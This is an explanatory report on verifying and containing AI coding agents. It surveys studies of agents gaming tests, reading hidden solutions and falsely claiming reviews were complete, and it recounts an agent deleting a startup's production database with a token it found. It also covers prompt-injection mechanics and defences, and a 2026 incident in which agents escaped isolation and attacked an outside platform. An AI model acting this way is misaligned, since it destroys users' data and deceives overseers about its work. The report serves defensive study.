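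The method is slow because the tests must rerun for every mutant. With 120 mutants and the shop's 25-minute suite, it would take 50 hours of machine time, so a team would normally mutate only the changed code and run only the relevant tests. *Adversarial Test-Hardening* describes a loop in which one model writes the tests and a second writes more tests to kill the surviving mutants, until no more die. The test runner decides whether each mutant is dead, so neither model judges its own work.

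Agents can do well by this measure. Pasternak and colleagues removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had agents write new ones. Claude Code's tests killed 82% of mutants on average, Cursor's 78% and Codex's 72%, compared with 63% for the original tests. The agents' advantage shrank on larger projects, where Codex roughly matched the human tests. Much of the advantage came from writing more tests. Each Claude Code test covered 2.2 lines of the program on average, compared with 8.5 for a human-written test.

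These scores use the existing code as the standard for correct behavior. If the refund rule still ignored earlier refunds, a test suite could kill every mutant without revealing the fault. A high score shows that the tests would detect many later changes to the code, but not that the code does what the user wanted.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by giving agents only a specification. It used 165 command-line programs, with an average of 74 mutants each, which were versions of the program that broke a single requirement. Tests written by the best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the mutants, although 96% of its tests passed on the correct program. Programs it wrote from the same specifications passed 92% of the reference tests.

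The study's design partly explains the low mutation score, because most of the mutants were so specific that only one reference test detected them. The study also has no comparison with people writing tests from the same specifications. Still, the missed cases are ordinary. One specification required a search command to accept several files, and a mutant ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so its tests missed the fault, much as the shop's tests missed the second refund.

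### Held-back tests and approved examples

A team can also hide some tests from the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined features that the specification already required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

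Zhao and colleagues call this gap "reward hacking", but most of it seems to come from incomplete work rather than cheating. In a database task, for example, agents often wrote separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows, and the two parts couldn't work together. Deliberate exploits were rare. In the clearest one, the agent produced a "compiler" that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program that chose between attempts had access only to the visible score, so it selected the version with the stored outputs.

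Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results. The gap grew by 25 points in the compiler task but fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task, though the database task had only 11 hidden tests. Hidden tests also become less useful if a team keeps using them to choose or repair the agent's work, because the agent then starts to fit them too.

Even a large, well-established test suite can leave out a whole kind of input. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs but only 83% of their hidden tests. Most failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs, which the standard suite did not cover.

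Tests can also use approved examples of correct output. A person checks one example, such as the refund email for a particular order, and saves it. A test then compares later output with the saved copy. An email is easier for a person to judge than test code. The agent must not be able to replace the approved copy, and details that would otherwise change on every run, such as the date, must be kept constant. Böckeler reports that some colleagues get good results with this method but that it suits some kinds of software better than others.

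### Agents that exploit tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating by giving agents tasks they could not pass honestly. Its tests were altered to contradict the written description, for example by expecting 5 where the correct answer was 4. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, so every pass counted as cheating.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of repository tasks with one altered expected value, and on 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On smaller, self-contained problems with one altered value, it cheated on only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that returned whatever answers the tests required.

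Zhong and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce cheating:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% on self-contained problems, but only from 66% to 54% on repository tasks |
| Hidden tests | Cheating fell to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Read-only tests | Agents could no longer edit the tests, but other exploits still worked |
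| An option to hand the task to a person | GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

Newer models still do this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) placed a folder containing the solution and the grading tests in each of 89 command-line tasks and recorded whether the agent opened those files. The instructions ranged from not mentioning shortcuts to explicitly banning the agent from reading the folder.

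| Model | No instruction | General warning | Explicit ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The note in the folder described the files' purpose but did not forbid reading them, so some cases in the first column may be ordinary exploration. On the other hand, the experiment detected only the shortcuts the researchers had planted.

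An agent's tendency to cheat also depends heavily on the test. Roth and colleagues ran four of these models, leaving out Gemini, on ImpossibleBench, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. The same four cheated on at most 2% of the tasks in another benchmark, EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated least of the four on ImpossibleBench but most often in the experiment with the folder.

Explicitly banning shortcuts helps only with the ones someone has anticipated. It is safer to keep solutions and hidden tests off the agent's machine, and to give the agent a way to report that a task is impossible.

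### Checking the work instead of the report

An agent's final message is also weak evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents using twelve models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code. Every set fitted in the model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

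In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It explicitly claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of those runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Together, these two groups made up 59% of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5 and 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest and highest shares of any model. Agents missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted when they falsely claimed a review was complete, compared with 32% when they touched every file.

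In a separate experiment, instructing agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents led them to cover more files. But in at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete, the agents still hid that they were incomplete. The study used only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behavior reliably, so the rates may be lower in everyday work.

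The harness's log of tool calls provides better evidence for this kind of task, since a program can compare the files in the log with the files in the request. For code, the environment should examine the submitted version itself. Jarmak cites a study in which one model submitted work in every trial but had solved the task in only 44%. A reliable final check might work like this:

1. Continuous integration copies the exact version the agent submitted to a clean machine.
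2. It restores the team's own copies of any protected tests and approved examples.
3. It runs the checks and confirms that the expected number of tests ran.
4. It stores the result with the versions of the code, the checks and the environment.

Hartman's framework, Consort, applies the same principle. The agent can't edit the tests during a unit of work, and the work passes only when the tests pass against a temporary copy of a real database. Hartman has not yet tested whether this produces better code.

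### Calibrating a reviewing model

A reviewing model can look for faults that tests don't cover, but it makes mistakes. Zhong and colleagues used Claude models to look for cheating in records of agents' work. The models caught 86% to 89% of cases on self-contained problems but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks. In some of the missed cases, the agent had justified its code as "backward compatibility", and the reviewing model accepted the explanation.

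A team can measure how reliable its reviewing model is by comparing the model's judgments with those of human experts. Jarmak recommends starting with written criteria that two experts can apply independently, such as "every requested behavior is present" rather than "high quality", which is too vague to check. The experts label the same sample separately, discuss their disagreements, revise the criteria and repeat with new examples. Once they agree well enough, the team tests the model on labeled examples that it did not use to write the model's prompt.

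The percentage of matching labels can be misleading. Applying Jarmak's example to code review, suppose an expert and a model each judge 100 changes:

| | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 85 | 5 |
| Expert rejects | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 changes, but the model missed half of the ten that the expert rejected. Both accept 90% of changes, so they would often agree even if their judgments were unrelated. The expected agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond this they achieved:

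κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

If an expert accepts 90% of changes, a model that accepts everything will agree with the expert 90% of the time, but its kappa will be zero. No value of kappa makes a model good enough for every purpose, so the team should also measure separately how many bad changes the model catches and how many good ones it rejects.

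Measuring how well an environment detects bad work requires enough bad examples. If 2% of changes are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defective changes, and missing one of them lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A team can deliberately include more defects, but it then has to adjust the results to match the proportions it sees in practice.

Suppose a model rejects 90% of defective changes and 10% of good ones. In a sample with equal numbers of defective and good changes, 90% of its rejections are correct. Among 1,000 real changes, 20 of them defective, it rejects 18 defective changes and 98 good ones, so only about 16% of its rejections are correct. That may be acceptable for optional comments, but if the model blocked every change it rejected, most of the blocked work would be sound.

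### When nobody stated the intention

Suppose a customer returns everything in an order that included 500 cents for shipping. The shop has always refunded shipping in such cases, but nobody wrote this down in the request or anywhere else. The agent decides that refunds cover only the goods, and writes code and tests to match. The type checker and linter find nothing wrong, and the tests pass. Mutation testing shows that the tests would detect a change to the rule. The reviewing model confirms that the code satisfies the request.

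Hidden tests and approved examples would help only if their author had thought about shipping. Böckeler argues that no sensor can establish correctness if people haven't clearly specified what they want. Neither ordinary programs nor reviewing models reliably catch misunderstood instructions or unnecessary features. Monitoring might not help in this case, because the refund never exceeds the payment and the program reports no error. The shop may find out only when a customer complains.

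## How is an agent kept from doing damage?

Most of the checks in the previous section happen after an agent has done its work. That is early enough to catch a wrong refund rule in a pull request, but too late to stop the agent from deleting a database or sending a password to a stranger. A team therefore has to limit what the agent can do and prepare to recover from any damage the limits don't prevent.

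### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeagerness. The agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. Someone at Anthropic asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.
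- An honest mistake. The agent misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it deletes something that looks like part of a test, but other people are using it.
- Prompt injection. Text planted in a file might tell the agent to post the contents of `.env`, where projects often keep passwords, to a web address "for validation".
- A misaligned model. The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, but that was before the July 2026 incident described below.

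Blocking the action works in all four cases, but instructions work in fewer. For example, a rule against deleting other people's files won't stop an agent that mistakenly thinks the files are its own.

### How often agents overreach

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the first cause. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of the passwords for the live system. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files, and it would still have passed a test that checked only whether the junk was gone.

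The benchmark has 500 such scenarios, all with harmless requests that an agent can complete without overstepping. The researchers made about 7,500 runs with four harnesses and six models. They logged shell commands and the harness's own tool calls, compared the files before and after, and applied fixed rules to decide whether the agent had gone out of bounds. Three of the models ran in all four harnesses:

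| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The first three columns of figures show the share of runs with at least one overeager action. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands's low rates to its asking before it continues. The other three products ran with permissive settings. OpenHands completed at least as many tasks as they did, although its rates leave out runs that timed out. The four products differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that asking caused the lower rates.

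The 17.1-point effect of removing the statement of scope, described earlier, came from a pilot with 76 hand-picked scenarios. In the main benchmark, which also varied the wording, the files and the distractions, the effect for the same harness and model was only 2.6 points. A sentence about scope is easy to include in every specification, but it provides weak protection.

The rates are probably somewhat too high. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that the automatic rules had caught every overeager one, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

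A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behavior in 19.5% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs. When asked only to move a database to a new structure, all four agents shown leaked the live system's passwords. SNARE adapts its scenarios to provoke this behavior, so its figure doesn't estimate how often agents overreach in everyday work.

### A database deletion

In April 2026, the agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS, a startup whose software runs car rental businesses. According to Crane, the company's founder, the deletion took nine seconds.

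Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes what happened from the side of Railway, the company that hosted the database:

1. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's machine. A token is a string of characters that a program uses like a password.
2. The agent used it to send Railway a request to delete a storage volume.
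3. The token gave access to everything in the account, so Railway's system accepted the request.
4. Railway's website would have held the deletion for 48 hours. The interface for programs, which the agent used, carried it out at once.

Crane wrote that the same request also deleted the backups, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports Crane's explanation that they were on the same volume as the live data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway later recovered all the data. PocketOS could not restore its data quickly, so its staff began rebuilding records by hand. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours.

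The agent had safety rules, and when Crane asked it for an explanation, it listed the ones it had broken. A model's account of its own behavior is poor evidence of why it acted, but the list shows that written rules hadn't been enough. Jarmak explains why in discussing a database incident. The possible damage depends on what the agent is able to do, and a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of those abilities, so the token still worked.

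### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Railway offers tokens that cover a whole account, a workspace, a project, or a single environment within a project. The PocketOS agent's mistake began in staging, a test copy of the system. If the agent's token had covered only staging, Railway would have refused to delete the production volume. Of the constraints in this section, least privilege would have limited the loss most directly.

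Limiting an agent's access works whatever causes a harmful action, and nobody has to predict the action. It doesn't protect the resources the agent needs for its task, so an agent with a staging token can still wipe the staging environment.

Someone has to work out what each task requires before issuing a narrow token, and the agent gets stuck if the token grants too little. A broad token avoids that trouble. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's own process for creating tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to choose.

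Giving an agent a narrow token also fails if the agent can find a broader one. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent got an authentication error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other tokens. A narrow token would only have caused the error sooner, so the team also has to remove old tokens from any place the agent can read.

### Short-lived credentials

If a credential expires after an hour, an agent that finds it the next day can't use it. Railway's newer connection for agents gives the agent's program short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. If PocketOS had used only this connection, the agent would not have found a long-lived token to reuse.

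Expiry doesn't limit what the agent does while the credential is valid, and no practical lifetime is shorter than nine seconds, so a short-lived credential also needs narrow access. Short lifetimes also require more frequent sign-ins, which is awkward for a job that runs overnight. A team can let a service outside the agent's sandbox renew the credential and attach it to approved requests. The agent then never holds the credential, though it can still misuse the requests the service approves.

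### Separate test and production systems

Separating the test system from production protects customers from mistakes made in testing only if the access rights are separate as well as the names. PocketOS had a staging system, but the token also gave access to production. Abdelwahab points out that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the provider's interface treats them the same, while an agent often doesn't.

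The test and live systems may still share services or data. If the shop's test site sends messages through the real email service, an agent testing refunds could email real customers. A test database copied from the live one can leak real addresses. To avoid this, the shop would have to use invented or anonymized data, pay for a second set of services, and keep them close enough to the originals for the test results to apply to the live site.

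Finished code also has to reach production somehow. Continuous integration can deploy it after the checks pass, using credentials that the agent never receives.

### File and network isolation

The operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer) enforces a sandbox's limits on files and network access, so the limits apply to shell commands and also to Python scripts, which the `rm -rf` hook from the first section can miss.

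In the PocketOS case, a sandbox that exposed only the project folder would have hidden a token stored elsewhere on the machine. One that blocked outside connections would have stopped the request to Railway.

A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. In Qu and colleagues' example, `.env.old` was in the folder the agent had to tidy. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) therefore treats sandboxing and permissions as separate controls that fail in different ways. An agent can delete the wrong file inside a sound sandbox, and a cautious approval policy can't contain a process that has escaped from one. If a product advertises a single "security layer", users can't tell which of these failures it prevents.

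An agent can also leak data through connections its sandbox permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where an injected instruction can make the agent send out private data in an ordinary-looking message. Allowing a code-sharing site creates the same problem. Anthropic's log includes an agent that tried to share a script for debugging by posting it to GitHub's snippet service.

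Anthropic calls isolation safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. For example, a coding agent regularly needs new libraries, so a team that blocks the internet has to provide its own copies or allow a connection to the site that distributes them.

### Permission rules

Permission rules determine which actions the harness allows, which it refuses and which need approval. They can distinguish between actions inside a sandbox. For example, a team might let the agent edit project files freely, require approval to delete one, and refuse any change sent straight to the main version of the code.

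Many of these rules match the text of a command, which makes them easy to write, but they can miss other ways of doing the same damage. A rule against `rm` would not have matched the web request that deleted PocketOS's database. Broad permissions are worse, because a rule that allows every Python command allows nearly anything the machine can do. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model replaces most permission prompts, switches off such rules when it starts, because many users have added them for convenience. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of dangerous rules will never be complete.

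This is also the main cost. Narrow rules interrupt people, who respond by broadening them until they protect very little.

The agent must not be able to change the rules. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write files, then disables the approval that tool required. Each change could look like routine maintenance. Keeping the rules and the protected tests outside the folders the agent can write to prevents all three changes.

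### Backups the agent can't reach

Jarmak describes a database incident in which the live data and the recovery data were in one "failure domain", so a single failure could affect both. A backup protects against an agent only if none of the agent's credentials can be used to delete it. One way to ensure this is to keep the backup in a separate account whose password never appears on a developer's machine.

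Backups limit data loss but don't prevent it. If a team backs up its data every *T* hours and a deletion happens at a random moment, the team loses *T*/2 hours of data on average and *T* at worst. A shop that takes 240 orders a day around the clock and backs up nightly would lose about 120 orders on average. Restoring the data also takes time, and the team won't know how long until it has practiced. Backups can't undo a leaked password or an email sent to a customer. They also require storage and time for practice restores.

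An undo period prevents most of the data loss. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) began delaying deletions requested by programs by 48 hours, as it already did for those requested on its website. The delay helps only if someone notices in time, and two days can pass over a weekend. It also covers only deletions, so it would not help if an agent set every price in a shop to zero.

### Why prompt injection is hard to filter out

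Web developers dealt with an older kind of injection, in which someone typed database commands into a form on a website. They solved it by sending their own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the database never ran the contents. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) credits the programmer Simon Willison with comparing the two problems. The same solution isn't available inside a language model, because the user's request, the code and any web page all reach it as one sequence of tokens. Training can teach a model to give some of that text less authority, but nothing guarantees that it will.

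Gertler and colleagues cite a reported vulnerability in a connection between Cursor and the database platform Supabase. Text written by outside users passed through the same workflow as trusted commands, so the agent could act on that text with its full access to the database.

A filter can look for suspicious text before the model reads it. Claude Code's auto mode scans tool results this way and adds a warning when something looks like an attack. But an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many ways, and harmless files often contain instructions too. For example, a project's README may include an instruction to run a setup script, which the agent should usually follow.

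Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attacker makes 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Defenses that look strong against a fixed set of attacks have often failed once attackers adapted. *Adaptive Evaluation* cites work on defenses built into the model's input and training, in which adapting the attacks raised their success rate from nearly zero to over 90%. In the paper's own small test, a defense enforced outside the model held up. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before they were adapted to it and 2.6% afterwards.

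Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attackers may be running out of successful attacks, especially against Google's Gemini models. But a more capable automated attacker could reliably make models follow instructions hidden in tool output, including models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. The instructions were for random, harmless actions, so a model couldn't pass by recognizing danger. Models may find it easier to refuse real attacks, which involve harmful actions.

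### Barriers that don't rely on detection

Some prompt injections will succeed, so a safer design limits the damage they can do. A widely used rule is that no agent should combine untrusted input, private data and outside communication without a barrier between them.

Suppose an agent at the shop investigates complaints and can read customers' messages, look up orders and send email. One message might contain an instruction to email the last thousand orders to a stranger. Removing any one of the three abilities would prevent this leak, because the agent would not see the instruction, would have no orders to send or would have no way to send them. When the job needs all three, the barrier could be a program that lets the agent email only the customer who complained, and only about that customer's orders.

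For a coding agent, the untrusted input may be a public bug report or a library's documentation, and posting a comment or opening a public pull request counts as outside communication. The rule addresses data theft, but it doesn't prevent a prompt injection from making the agent delete files or add a security flaw to the code, since those need only untrusted input and write access.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six ways of building barriers into the agent itself. In the simplest, the model selects actions from a fixed list and never receives their results. This prevents injected text in a result from affecting the agent, but it also means the agent can't react to the results.

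Another pattern, plan-then-execute, has the agent write its whole list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends checking that plan against security rules and then keeping it unchanged. An injection then can't add a step, but it can still alter a step's contents, such as the text of an email.

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, adds controls on the data that moves between steps. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts. Applied to the request "Email the customer in ticket 52 the status of their order", they would work like this:

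1. A privileged model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program. The program reads the ticket, extracts the order number, looks up the order and emails the status to the customer.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns the order number.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where every value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those origins against a policy. The shop's policy might allow details of an order to go only to the email address stored with that order.

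An instruction in the ticket to send out the order list has no effect, because the program contains no such step. If text in the ticket causes the quarantined model to return someone else's order number, the policy blocks the email. *Open Challenges* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, while completing about as many tasks as an agent without it.

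The protection depends on the quality of the policies, which someone has to write. *Adaptive Evaluation* cites AgentDyn, a later benchmark of more realistic tasks, which revealed problems with assigning policies and excessive blocking in CaMeL and similar systems.

Tracking data also has a theoretical gap, which *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes formally. Suppose a program sends one of two standard replies depending on what the quarantined model finds in some private notes. Neither reply contains any private text, so a check on where the text came from lets both through. But the recipient learns something about the notes by seeing which reply was sent. To prevent this, the system has to track what influenced the choice of step as well as the data within each step.

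These patterns work better for office tasks with predictable steps than for debugging, where the next command depends on the last test's output. For most coding work, isolating the whole agent is more practical. For example, an agent that reads public bug reports can work in a sandbox that holds no passwords or customer data and has very limited network access.

### The July 2026 incident and OpenAI's response

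All these barriers depend on the isolation holding. In July 2026, it failed during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

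Unintended faults in the benchmark gave many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked. Agents joined in even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks, so a clearer statement of scope might not have stopped them. METR's account is limited because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

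The evaluation ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. Gertler and colleagues cite OpenAI's preliminary finding that, in a test developed after the incident, a production harness and system prompt could cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. The result comes from one test, but it is a reason to protect evaluations and internal experiments at least as well as finished products.

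OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that sandboxing should not be the only means of containing highly capable models. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and a further boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of this containment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

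Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the testing agents got out of the virtual machines, and that OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. Engadget also reports that many of the models now trained in isolation will later have to browse the web, so OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored pages for them to practice on.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and replayed the July activity through it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The designers knew about the July incident when they built the system, so the replay was an easier test than a new attack would be. In September, the monitoring flagged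 a different breach within 15 minutes, while it was still under way, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Once someone decides to stop a job, a central service called Control Room can cut off the model's output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job needs this service's authorization to keep querying the model, and that all queries fail if the service goes down. The cutoff takes up to 35 seconds, which is fast enough to interrupt an attack that develops over days. But the PocketOS agent completed its deletion in nine seconds, so a limit has to block that kind of request before it runs.

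## How is work organised when it lasts for hours or is split among many agents?

The bug fix in the first section took a few tool calls. Agents also build whole applications, which can take thousands of calls over many sessions, and some teams put hundreds of agents on one project. At that scale, small errors accumulate, sessions crash or run out of context, and agents interfere with one another's work.

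### How errors build up

Suppose a task has twenty steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and all must succeed, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Checking each step and retrying failures raises that figure. If a check catches a share *d* of failed steps, and the agent retries each of those once with the same chance of success *p*, each step succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*. With *p* = 0.95 and a check that catches 80% of failures, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time and all twenty succeed about 79% of the time. If the check catches every failure, all twenty succeed 95% of the time.

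Checking after every step also reduces the work that has to be redone. A team that tests only at the end, and starts over whenever the result is wrong, needs 2.8 complete runs on average, or 56 steps. With a perfect check after every step, the agent redoes only the failed steps and needs about 21 steps in total.

The steps in a real task aren't independent. A requirement misread in step two can spoil everything after it, and an agent that fails a step once may well fail it again in the same way. The arithmetic is still the reason most procedures for long tasks use small units of work with a check after each.

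### Carrying a task from one session to the next

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes two common failures when agents were building a web application, such as a copy of claude.ai, over many sessions. Early on, the agent attempted too much at once and ran out of context with a feature half built, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see many working features and declare the job finished.

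In Anthropic's solution, the first session gets a different prompt from the rest. That session writes a set-up script, a progress log and a list of features, then makes a first commit. For the claude.ai copy, the list had more than 200 features, each marked as failing. An entry also contains the steps for testing the feature, such as clicking "New Chat" and confirming that a new conversation appears in the sidebar. Each later session makes a limited amount of progress, updates the log and leaves the code in a state that a developer could merge. The list shows a session that might otherwise stop early which features still fail.

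Because these files are on disk, they survive a full context window or a crash. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends that the progress file also list failed approaches and why they failed, since later sessions will otherwise try them again. It also recommends that the agent commit and push after every meaningful unit of work, which limits what a crash can destroy. In a few days, Claude Opus 4.6 used this method to build a program whose predictions of the afterglow of the Big Bang were within 1% of an established program's.

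A progress file can be wrong, because the agent writes it. Jarmak recounts a practitioner's story in which a new agent resumed a task and found the checklist nearly complete, although the previous attempt had changed no files. The agent ticked off the remaining items and declared the task complete, also without changing any files. Jarmak recommends storing outside evidence with each completed step, such as a commit identifier or a test result. A team can test its saved files by stopping an agent partway through a task and checking whether a replacement, given only those files, chooses the same next step.

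Sometimes a harness should restart the agent even though nothing has crashed. Unlike compaction, which lets the same session continue, a context reset starts an empty session with only a handoff document. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled. Anthropic added resets because compaction alone didn't fix this, then removed them with Claude Opus 4.5, which mostly didn't have the problem.

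A handoff works best if it consolidates the specification. Suppose the user of the orders page asks for 50 orders per page, changes this to 100 an hour later, and then adds that links should keep the search term. The new session starts from a document that contains only the current requirements, whereas a shortened history might contain both numbers. Anything the document omits is lost, so it is worth having a person read it before the session starts.

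### Repeating until the checks pass

Agents sometimes find a reason to stop partway through a long task. A common remedy is the "Ralph loop", a script that sends the agent back to work each time it stops. Anthropic gives an example that repeats up to 20 times, or until the agent outputs "DONE" to confirm that it has reached the required accuracy. A loop that ends when a test program reports success is more reliable, because it doesn't leave the agent to decide whether the work is finished.

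*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes running sixteen agents in an endless loop. They ran nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, which cost just under $20,000. The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates C code into machine code. It could build the core of the Linux operating system.

Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and other feedback, because an agent in a loop will solve whatever problem the tests define. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added continuous integration to reject such changes. Agents would spend hours running tests, so the test program had a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when its own change had broken something, and the samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

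### Separating the builder from the judge

Anthropic also tested a harness that splits long work among three roles. A planner expands a request of a few sentences into a full specification. A generator builds one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would. Before each feature is built, the generator and evaluator agree on criteria for judging it, which numbered 27 for one level editor.

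Given a one-sentence request for a program that makes video games, a single agent produced an application in which the game's characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent harness produced a playable game, but it cost more than 20 times as much. Each setup was run only once, and nobody gave the single agent a comparable budget, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the roles.

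The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment. At first it found real problems, but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into separate features and ran the evaluator only after the build. Building a music program this way took about four hours and $124. The evaluator still caught important gaps, including a record button that switched on and off without recording any sound. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is at the edge of what the model can do alone.

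### Retrying without repeating an outside effect

An agent can safely rerun a test, but repeating a refund pays the customer twice. Suppose an agent finishes the shop's refund code and opens a pull request, but its machine fails before the agent records this. The task still looks unfinished, so the harness starts a second agent, which opens another pull request for the same change.

Jarmak explains that a crash between opening a pull request and recording it leaves the record wrong, whichever step comes first. The record lists a pull request that was never opened if the agent records it first, and omits one that exists if the agent opens it first.

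The usual solution is to attach a stable key to the request, such as `task-311/open-pull-request`. The service that receives the request stores the key with the result. When the second agent sends the same key, the service returns the existing pull request instead of opening another. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once.

The key must identify the intended action. If each attempt uses a new key, the service treats a retry as new work. If the key identifies only the customer, the service may reject a second, legitimate refund. The service must also check that the key is unused and claim it in one indivisible step before acting. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass the check.

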